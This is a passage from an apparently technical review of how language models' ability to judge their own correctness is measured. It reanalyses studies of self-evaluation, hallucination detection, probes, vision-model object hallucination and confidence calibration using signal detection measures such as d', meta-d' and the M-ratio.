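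To test whether the trained Qwen models judged their own ability or only the difficulty of the problems, Yang and colleagues had OLMoE, a model from another family, attempt each programming problem 32 times. They then built a rule that delegated the problems hardest for OLMoE. The rule delegated exactly as many problems as the Qwen model did, so differences in threshold could not affect the comparison. The Qwen models' choices beat the rule by 0.05 to 0.06 on macro F1, an average of the F1 scores for the two choices. Their choices also correlated with their own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's (0.22 to 0.32), and much less with OLMoE's after controlling for their own (0.04 to 0.09).

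This is evidence of knowledge specific to the model, although the margin over the rule is small. The evidence also depends on how well OLMoE's success rate measures general difficulty. OLMoE is a single model from a different family, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect difficulty that other Qwen models share. A stricter test would use several models of similar ability, including other Qwen models.

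Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, removes the effect of task difficulty in another way, by comparing attempts at the same task. He trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model to state, at every step of a task in a simulated household, text game or online shop, how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Training on recorded attempts raised AUROC over all steps from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Much of that could come from the course of the episode, since a predictor reached 0.79 to 0.86 using only the number of steps taken and the length of the output. In live tasks, the trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task.

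Comparing a model's attempts at the same question is too strict for trivia, however. A model that recognises a gap in its knowledge will do so every time the question comes up, and this comparison would give it no credit. Comparing the model with other models, as Yang and colleagues did, keeps that kind of self-knowledge in the score.

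## Asking a model whether its own answer is wrong

A model that judges its finished answer has more information than one that predicts beforehand whether it knows the answer. It can check the answer against the question, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Most research on this judgment is called hallucination detection, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

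### Few errors caught, good sensitivity

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered in a few words and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, and it had to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct. In a last prompt, they showed it this verdict and asked for the answer it now believed to be right.

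Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. (The published d' of 1.67 and c of −1.34 imply 69% for the second rate, as does another figure in the paper.)

On 1,000 typical questions, Gemma would get 755 right and 245 wrong. It would reject about 75 of the wrong answers and about 11 of the correct ones. It therefore misses most of its errors, but it is roughly twenty times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, and nearly nine in ten of its rejections are correct. Gemma can tell its right answers from its wrong ones quite well, but it rejects an answer only when the evidence against that answer is strong.

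Kumaran and colleagues call this criterion "strongly conservative", which in signal detection usually means reluctant to say yes. Under the convention used here, a c of −1.34 is a strong lean towards yes. "Conservative" makes sense if the model is treated as an error detector, because it rarely reports an error. If the question had been "is your answer wrong?" and the verdicts had stayed the same, the hit rate would be 0.31, the false-alarm rate 0.015, d' still 1.67 and c +1.34.

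Some bias towards yes is reasonable, because most of the answers are right. If the two curves have equal width, a threshold midway between them would catch 80% of the errors but also reject about 150 of the 755 correct answers, and the share of correct verdicts would fall from 82% to 80%. That share would be highest, at 84%, with a c of about −0.7. Gemma's bias towards yes is about twice as large.

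Two more sets of verdicts in the paper show how misleading the share of errors caught can be. One is from Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia, and the other is from Gemma on MNLI, a task in which the model labels the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The MNLI figures cover only the neutral trials, because Gemma endorsed nearly all its answers on the rest.

| Model and task | H | F | Errors caught | d' | c |
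|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.98 | 0.69 | 31% | 1.67 | −1.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 0.95 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.63 | −0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B, sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.34 | 66% | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Gemma is twice as good on sentence pairs as on trivia when scored by errors caught, but only about a third as good when scored by d', because it also rejects 45% of its correct answers on sentence pairs. Qwen catches many more trivia errors than Gemma with nearly the same d'. The equal-width assumption is doubtful for type 2 judgments like these, but the two models' scores stay close without it. If the curve for correct answers were a quarter wider than the curve for wrong answers, d_a would be 1.96 for Gemma and 1.81 for Qwen. If it were a fifth narrower, the values would be 1.36 and 1.44.

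The threshold also affects how many errors get a second attempt. Gemma replaced 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Either way, the replacement was right about a third of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

### Answers the model did not give

Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma judge foils, which are wrong answers from another source. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote a hard foil (plausible and close to the right answer), an easy foil (on topic but clearly wrong) and an unrelated one. Each foil appeared in the prompt as "the candidate's answer".

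| Answer judged | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 0.59 | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Hard foil | 0.31 | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Easy foil | 0.11 | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated foil | 0.02 | 5.08 | −0.14 |

The hit rate stayed at 97% or more throughout. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the lean towards yes reflects how hard the answer is to judge rather than a fixed habit.

The numbers support a narrower conclusion. The midpoint between the two curves, where c is 0, moves when the wrong answers become easier to reject. Rearranging the two formulas gives:

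c = d'/2 − z(H)

If the hit rate stays the same, c rises by half of any increase in d', even though the model's threshold for accepting an answer hasn't changed. Suppose Gemma's threshold stays two standard deviations below the peak of the correct-answer curve, where it accepts 98% of correct answers. Then c would be −1.1 for its own answers, −0.7 for hard foils and −0.5 for easy ones, which is close to the published values. A fixed threshold doesn't fit the published value for unrelated foils, where it would give about +0.5. But for the first three rows, most of the change in c could have come from differences in the wrong answers alone.

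The table is less reliable than it looks for two reasons. First, foils are wrong by construction, so they cannot produce hits, and the description of the experiment doesn't specify which correct answers were used to calculate the hit rates. Second, the d' of 5.08 is imprecise. Together with its c, it implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, but the published rate is 2%, and that small difference alone changes d' by about 0.35.

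The experiment does not show that Gemma favours answers because they are its own, either. Its own errors are the wrong answers it found most probable, so they should be harder to reject than anything GPT-4o made up. Separating authorship from plausibility would take the same wrong answer under both labels, "your answer" and "the candidate's answer". (Whether a model can recognise its own text is a different question, which a later section takes up.)

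### What the activations predict

The paper mainly examines what happens inside the model before it gives the verdict. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations at the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to verify. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether Gemma would output Y or N.

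| Predictor of the Y/N verdict | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Best combination of outward signals | 0.908 | 0.715 |
| Probe | 0.986 | 0.958 |

The probe predicts Gemma's verdicts on its own answers much better than stated confidence does. Its advantage is largest on wrong answers, where it separates the errors Gemma will flag from those it won't. The verdict is therefore largely determined before the model processes the request for it.

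The probe mainly predicts the verdict. Its score correlates at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but at only 0.46 with whether the answer is correct. The comparison with stated confidence also favours the probe, because Gemma stated its confidence in an earlier prompt and on a coarse scale, while the probe reads the same forward pass that produces the verdict. Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy readout of a richer internal signal about accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.986 for predicting the verdict does not establish that the signal is about accuracy.

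The better evidence concerns correction. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals combined scored 0.475, no better than chance. In Qwen the figures were 0.679 and 0.575. The probe therefore picks up a little information about the model's knowledge that its verdict and confidence leave out.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the verdicts merely follow how hard the question looks. They replaced the answer in the prompt with an uninformative average and left the question intact. On 1,000 questions, Gemma's d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on the answer. Qwen's d' fell only from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of its apparent ability to detect errors remained without the answer. The researchers suggest that Qwen gets some information about difficulty from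 the question alone.

Scoring by d' mattered in this experiment because the damage also moved Gemma's threshold. The average log-probability advantage of Y over N fell from 14.2 to −4.2, so a count of errors caught would have risen even as the model lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Probes that follow the model's own verdict

A probe trained on a model's verdicts about its own answers learns to predict those verdicts. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that training the probe on correctness instead may not solve this problem. The model's verdicts usually agree with the truth, so a probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may have learned to detect either correctness or the model's verdict.

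To test whether a probe tracks truth or the model's own verdict, Lu gave four models of up to 14 billion parameters questions about mathematics and film actors, and had them answer each question eight times. When a model got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, Lu selected one right and one wrong answer. The model then judged both, and Lu kept the pair only if both verdicts were confident. The informative cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe that tracks truth should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe that tracks the model's verdict should do the reverse.

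The simplest probe was the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, computed without using the verdicts. Lu built it on one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight combinations of model and direction, it tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874. A probe that tracked truth would have tended to rank the right answers higher, giving an AUROC below 0.5.

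Response bias cannot explain this, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the problem lies in what the score measures. If a developer adds such a probe as a second check on the model's verdicts, it will tend to miss the same errors the model misses.

Lu chose cases where the truth and the model's verdict disagree, so the result does not show how often a probe would go wrong in ordinary use, where the two mostly agree. The study tested only directions computed from averages, and a more flexible probe might detect truth where these do not. The verdict may also reflect commitment to an answer rather than an assessment of it.

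### Scores made of hits alone

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 21.9% of its own hallucinations when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step first. Both numbers are hit rates. The question was "Does the input contain misinformation?", so a hit is a yes to a false sentence.

The false-alarm rates are not in the headline, but the paper gives precision, the share of yes-answers that are right, and says that the test had 26,803 true and 26,803 false sentences. With equal numbers of each:

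F = H × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

| Model and prompt | H | Precision | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | 0.219 | 0.851 | 0.038 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 0.582 | 0.838 | 0.113 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 0.233 | 0.868 | 0.035 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.104 | 1.47 | 0.52 |

The rebuilt rates reproduce the published accuracies for both models. The paper's third model, Llama 3.1 70B, is missing from the table because its published scores are inconsistent with equal numbers of true and false sentences.

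Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-3.5 Turbo more sensitive, and this holds whether the curve for false sentences is somewhat wider or somewhat narrower than the curve for true ones. But reasoning also greatly lowered the model's threshold for calling a sentence false, which accounts for most of the rise in the hit rate. The change in threshold alone would have raised the hit rate from 22% to 50%, compared with 29% for the change in d' alone.

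False alarms tripled, but precision hardly changed because hits rose nearly as fast. Precision also depends on the base rate. If one sentence in ten were false instead of one in two, only 37% of the step-by-step warnings would be right.

The same gap affects the finding about topics. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies and fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues found that hit rates rise with the popularity of the things a sentence mentions, and they infer that models detect hallucinations when they have enough knowledge. That is plausible, but a model that more often calls sentences about geography false, whether or not they are, would show the same pattern of hits. False-alarm rates by topic would distinguish between these explanations.

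The phrase "its own hallucinations" also needs qualifying. The researchers told the model to turn a true sentence into a false one by changing a key word, for example making a Scottish musician Irish. These sentences resemble foils more than spontaneous errors. As a check, they blanked out the changed word and had the model fill the gap. It chose the same false word 3.17% of the time, compared with about 0.8% expected by chance, so the false sentences are only weakly related to what the model might say unprompted.

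### The same model, near chance

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) prompted eleven small open models to judge their own correctness on TriviaQA, as a baseline for the gradient-based detector in *Grad Detect*. The models said yes to about 78% of the queries, whether or not they had answered correctly, and their verdicts were right 49% to 54% of the time.

The test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so these figures determine the hit and false-alarm rates. If every model said yes to 78% of the answers, the most accurate one would have a hit rate of 0.82, a false-alarm rate of 0.74 and a d' of about 0.3. The least accurate would have a d' of about −0.1. For both, c is about −0.8. The published AUROCs, from 0.52 to 0.57, are consistent with sensitivity this low.

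Kamat and colleagues take this as confirmation that language models lack reliable introspective access to the limits of their knowledge. However, one of their eleven models was Qwen 2.5 7B, which reached a d' of 1.63 on the same collection of questions in the work of Kumaran and colleagues. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the model in that study would have said yes in 73% of cases and judged 72% correctly. In *Grad Detect*, it judged 54% correctly. The model was about equally ready to say yes in both studies, and the difference is almost entirely in sensitivity.

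Something in the procedure must be responsible, perhaps the wording of the prompt, the length of the answers, or how the answer is presented to the model for judging. A poor result with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do.

A third study falls in between. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. It scores self-evaluation by the probability a model gives to the label "False" for its own output, which requires no threshold. For four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average AUROC on question answering was between 0.68 and 0.77, which corresponds to a d' of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It was higher for every model on mathematics, between 0.76 and 0.82, but close to chance on some other tasks. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 on a multilingual reading test.

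Stated confidence was weaker than self-evaluation on question answering in all four models. For the two Llama models, self-evaluation was in turn weaker than perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words as it wrote them. Self-evaluation can therefore be better than chance without being better than a simple statistic of the model's output.

### Objects that are not in the picture

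Researchers who work on image models met the problem early. Models that describe pictures often mention objects that are not there. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called POPE, which asks a model direct questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The model's answers are type 1 judgments about the picture. The test uses 500 pictures with six questions each, half about objects that are present and half about absent ones.

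POPE reported the share of yes-answers alongside the usual scores, which is enough to calculate the other rates. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the false-alarm rate is twice the share of yes-answers, minus the hit rate. POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random version picks them at random, the popular version picks objects common across the whole collection of pictures, and the adversarial version picks objects that often appear with the ones in the picture.

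| Model and absent objects | Accuracy | F1 | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, random | 54% | 0.69 | 0.998 | 0.91 | 1.54 | −2.11 |
| MiniGPT-4, random | 78% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 1.55 | −0.16 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 89% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 2.52 | −0.29 |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 81% | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.04 | −0.53 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 74% | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 1.64 | −0.68 |

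LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 have the same d' but very different accuracies. LLaVA's d' is too uncertain to show that it sees as well as MiniGPT-4 and merely answers yes too often. It depends on three misses in 1,500 questions, and would be 1.9 with one miss or 1.3 with six. LLaVA's yes-or-no answers are too lopsided to measure how well it sees. That would have required graded scores, such as the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

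The paper's main score was F1. Another model, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to nearly every question and still scored 0.67, only 0.02 below LLaVA. The next column listed the share of yes-answers, so readers could see this bias.

The POPE paper compared the models' answers with captions the same models had written, to check that the answers reflect what the models perceive. InstructBLIP answered yes when asked about all 664 objects it had mentioned in its captions. That consistency supports POPE as a test of perception, but it is discouraging for error detection, because if any of those objects was not in the picture, asking about it did not expose the mistake.

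The three InstructBLIP rows show the foil experiment's pattern in reverse. The hit rate stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 45% as the absent objects become more plausible. As a result, d' falls and c shifts towards yes, even though the model's threshold may not have changed. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the model and the particular set of wrong items.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches for the pictures most likely to make an image model report an object that isn't there. It covers 380 kinds of object and searches billions of pictures from the web, whereas POPE draws on 80 kinds in one curated collection. DASH first produces queries likely to mislead a given image model. Some are text descriptions written by a language model, and others are artificial pictures adjusted until the image model reports an object that a separate object detector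 does not find. DASH then retrieves real pictures that resemble the queries and keeps those on which the image model says yes and the detector finds nothing. Finally, it checks whether similar pictures have the same effect.

For three models, the search found more than 950,000 such pictures in over 19,000 clusters. Some of the mistakes are easy to understand, like reporting a cello in a picture of sheet music. Others are odd, such as when PaliGemma, a small model from Google, reported a leopard in pictures of beads, possibly because some beads have a leopard pattern.

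The search kept only pictures on which the three models erred, so these pictures can't show how often those models err in general. Testing other models is fairer, and Augustin and colleagues found that the pictures also misled seven other models, including one with 72 billion parameters. They built a new benchmark, DASH-B, to measure such errors more reliably than POPE can.

The choice of benchmark can affect scores more than large differences between models do. Suppose a model correctly says no to 96% of the absent objects on an easy test like POPE and to 49% on a hard one like DASH-B, with the same hit rate on both. Its d' would be about 1.8 lower on the hard test, a bigger gap than the one between InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 on POPE's random objects. Its c would also be about 0.9 further towards yes.

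## Calibration and discrimination in confidence ratings

Instead of asking for a yes or no, a researcher can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, or derive a confidence level from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. These confidence ratings can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, also called type 2 sensitivity, is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The most popular scores measure calibration alone or combine it with discrimination.

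### Calibration error and the Brier score

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For both scores, 0 is perfect.

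Three hypothetical models each get 700 of 1,000 questions right. The first always reports 70% confidence. The second, an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), reports 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. The third reports 90% on half of the questions and gets 90% of those right, and reports 50% on the other half and gets 50% of those right.

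| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% if right, 99% if wrong | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 90% or 50%, both accurate | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The second is badly overconfident about its errors, yet a user who noticed the pattern in its ratings could identify every error. The first model scores better on both ECE and the Brier score.

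*How to measure metacognition* explains how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.21 for all three models. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower value is better. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. The first model scores 0.21 + 0 − 0, the second 0.21 + 0.29 − 0.21, and the third 0.21 + 0 − 0.04. Because the Brier score includes outcome variance, it also rewards plain accuracy. A model that gets 90% of questions right and always says 90% scores 0.09, better than any of the three, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

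Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. A developer with enough marked answers could replace the second model's 99% with 0% and make its confidence perfect. Relabelling can't help the first model, because it gives every answer the same rating. A change in calibration is therefore weak evidence of a change in self-knowledge. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) mention in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. This doesn't show whether GPT-4 also became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

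The textbook also warns that stated confidence and confidence derived from token probabilities measure different things. A model's token probabilities may be informative when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

### Why better answers make confidence look better

Type 2 AUROC doesn't measure calibration. It uses only the order of the confidence ratings, so adding ten points to every rating doesn't change the score. But the score does depend on how well the model does the task.

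A model with no evidence in a two-choice task gets half of its answers right by luck, and nothing available to it distinguishes those answers from the rest. Its type 2 AUROC must therefore be 0.5, however well it could judge evidence if it had any. When the evidence improves, more of the right answers rest on strong evidence, while most errors still come from weak evidence near the threshold, so confidence separates right answers from errors more easily.

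The size of this effect follows from the two-curve model. Suppose the answers have no bias and confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the threshold, which is the best use anyone could make of it. With p = Φ(d'/2) for the share of right answers:

type 2 AUROC = [Φ(d'/√2) − p²] ÷ [2p(1 − p)]

| d' on the task | Accuracy | Best type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
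| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A model could therefore score an area of 0.75 by using good evidence poorly or by using weaker evidence more effectively. *How to measure metacognition* points out that bias in the answers themselves also changes the area.

That paper applies the same reasoning to a 1999 study of people, in which Kruger and Dunning reported that the worst performers on several tests misjudged their own performance the most. They concluded that incompetence leaves people unable to recognise it. But worse performers would give noisier confidence ratings even if they used their evidence perfectly. Kruger and Dunning also asked for only one overall rating per test, which can't separate poor discrimination from a general reluctance to give oneself a low mark.

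One solution is to adjust the difficulty of each model's questions so that all the models reach the same accuracy. The alternative is to measure confidence relative to performance, as meta-d' does.

### Building meta-d'

Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The ideal observer is a hypothetical judge that bases its confidence on exactly the same evidence as its answer, and is confident whenever that evidence is far enough from the threshold on either side. With two levels of confidence, the calculation has four steps.

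1. Compute d' and c for the task. Suppose a model sorts sentences into spoken and written ones with a d' of 2 and a c of 0, which makes 84% of its answers right.
2. Compute the type 2 rates. Suppose the model is sure of 59% of its right answers and 26% of its wrong ones.
3. Compare these rates with those of an ideal observer that has the same d'. One that was sure of 59% of its right answers would be sure of only 14% of its wrong ones, so the model's confidence is worse than its evidence allows.
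4. Lower the ideal observer's d' until its rates match the model's. At a d' of 1.4, an ideal observer that is sure of 59% of its right answers is also sure of 26% of its wrong ones. Meta-d' is therefore 1.4.

The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', here 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7. On the usual interpretation, the model lost 30% of the evidence behind its answers by the time it rated its confidence. A ratio of 1 would mean it lost none. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information after answering, for example by noticing a mistake.

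Real data need a more elaborate fit because, as Barrett and colleagues show, the overall type 2 rates do not determine a unique meta-d'. The calculation therefore handles the ratings for each answer ("spoken" and "written" in the example) separately. It keeps the ideal observer's answer threshold in the same relative position as the model's and finds the meta-d' that best fits both sets of ratings. With a five-point scale, it fits all the levels at once.

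Unlike meta-d', the simpler type 2 d' shifts with the confidence threshold. For the ideal observer with a d' of 2, type 2 d' is 1.0 if it is sure of 90% of its right answers, 1.3 if it is sure of 59%, and 1.5 if it is sure of 19%. Its meta-d' is 2 in all three cases, because only its readiness to say "sure" has changed.

### Assumptions and unstable cases

The standard version of meta-d' assumes a task with two possible answers, evidence that follows two normal distributions with equal variance (some versions allow unequal variances), and confidence based on the same evidence as the answer. It also assumes that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that variation in accuracy and confidence comes from the judge's internal noise. Test sets for language models rarely meet this condition. If some sentences are obviously easier than others, a model can get a higher M-ratio by rating each sentence's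 difficulty. The same shortcut weakens "do you know the answer?" as a test of self-access.

The cause of a low M-ratio is also ambiguous. The model may have noisy evidence when it rates its confidence, or it may have good evidence but apply ratings such as "sure" inconsistently.

Like d', meta-d' becomes unstable when rates are close to 0 or 1. Barrett and colleagues suggest using it only when the type 2 rates for each answer lie between 0.05 and 0.95. They suggest the same range for the fitted ideal observer's hit and false-alarm rates on the task itself. This second condition excludes very good performance even when all the type 2 rates look moderate, because an unbiased ideal observer with a d' above 3.3 has a false-alarm rate below 0.05.

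The M-ratio is also unreliable when d' is close to 0, because small errors in d' then produce extreme ratios. With a meta-d' of 0.3, the M-ratio is 1.5 if d' is 0.2 and 3 if d' is 0.1.

Even in ordinary cases, the M-ratio does not completely remove the effect of task performance. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that a weak dependence remains and that the M-ratio has poor test-retest reliability at the usual numbers of trials. Researchers can largely solve the reliability problem with language models by running thousands of trials, but more trials do not correct a wrong assumption. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, accepts such criticisms but found that three other measures performed only about as well as the M-ratio and none clearly beat it.

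### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied meta-d' to tasks that suit it. They gave three models from August and September 2025 one sentence at a time, each in a new conversation, and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others. (The study's other experiments, on how models react to risk, concern the threshold and not confidence ratings.)

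| Task and model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment, Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing, GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing, Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
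| Missing word, GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word, Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.86, 0.87 and 0.83 in the three tasks, with no significant differences. Its confidence looks much better on sentiment (0.87) than on speech or writing (0.73) when measured by type 2 AUROC. Across all nine combinations, type 2 AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'.

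When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly agreed. They can disagree when both the model and the task change. For example, DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing, but a lower M-ratio.

The researchers attribute the swings in AUROC to d', but the rating scale probably contributes too. They note that the models used the whole scale only for sentiment. In the other tasks, Mistral used little more than two of the five points. Coarse ratings lower AUROC, as Levi and colleagues found when they simulated short scales. With finely graded confidence, GPT-5's three meta-d' values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84. Task performance would then explain roughly half of the gap between sentiment and speech or writing, and coarse ratings would explain the rest. Coarse ratings also make Mistral's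 AUROC of 0.55 on missing words look close to chance. Its meta-d' of 0.86 would give an AUROC of about 0.64 on a fine scale.

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so every model's confidence ratings reflected only some of the evidence behind its answers. GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek is harder to interpret because GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek ran in its non-thinking mode, so the comparison is partly between settings.

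### How the rating scale changes the result

In *Beyond 0–100* (first posted in March 2026 as *Rescaling Confidence*), Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the numbers a model can choose from affect the quality of its confidence ratings. They gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and varied the rating scale.

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 different values, and the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions. This clustering is a particular problem for ECE because it leaves most bins empty or nearly empty. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated at 100, so that single value would contribute about 0.14 to its ECE of 0.15.

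Dai and Wang measured discrimination with M-ratios. All six models did a little better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one, as did a seventh model added for this comparison. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made them all worse.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
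| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Irregular scales also lowered the ratios. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and 77% of its ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

These ratios use a type 2 d' instead of meta-d', so they are not M-ratios in the sense explained above. Dai and Wang describe meta-d' in the standard way, but their formula is z of the type 2 hit rate minus z of the type 2 false-alarm rate, where "high confidence" means a rating above a fixed point, 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. The result changes with that threshold. For the ideal observer with a d' of 2, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, depending only on how often the observer was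 sure. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is 0.03 to 0.08, which is smaller than that range.

Changing the scale also changes which ratings count as high. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rating of 95 is above the 90% point, so it counts as high. On a scale from 60 to 100, that point is 96, so a model that still gives 95 now counts as unsure. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 counts as high. Some differences between scales may come from this shift rather than from better or worse judgments.

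The division also doesn't correct for task performance. The published values imply a d' between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models on the usual scale, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. The formula for this d' also uses the confidence ratings, so it isn't a separate measure of task performance.

Gemini's published AUROC of 0.79 is also hard to reconcile with its accuracy. It was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those it rated at 100, so its most common rating carried almost no information. In a single pooled set of answers with these figures, its AUROC could be at most 0.57. Averaging over three sets of questions might explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it. The preference for round numbers is the firmest result here. The recommendation to use a scale from 0 to 20 needs to be tested with a measure that does not depend on a fixed cut-off.

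### Open-ended answers

Most questions people ask language models have more than two possible answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) applied the M-ratio to such questions and then withdrew it.

The study tested four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two versions of Llama 3 8B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google. They answered every question at seven temperatures, which control how random the output is, for a total of 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log probability of the words in the answer, so the models did not have to report their confidence.

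In the March version, Mistral had the lowest M-ratio (0.85), and Gemma and the base Llama model had the highest (1.05). Cacioli recommended models with a high M-ratio for systems that decline to answer when confidence is low. The July 2026 version replaces the M-ratio with another measure and reverses the ranking.

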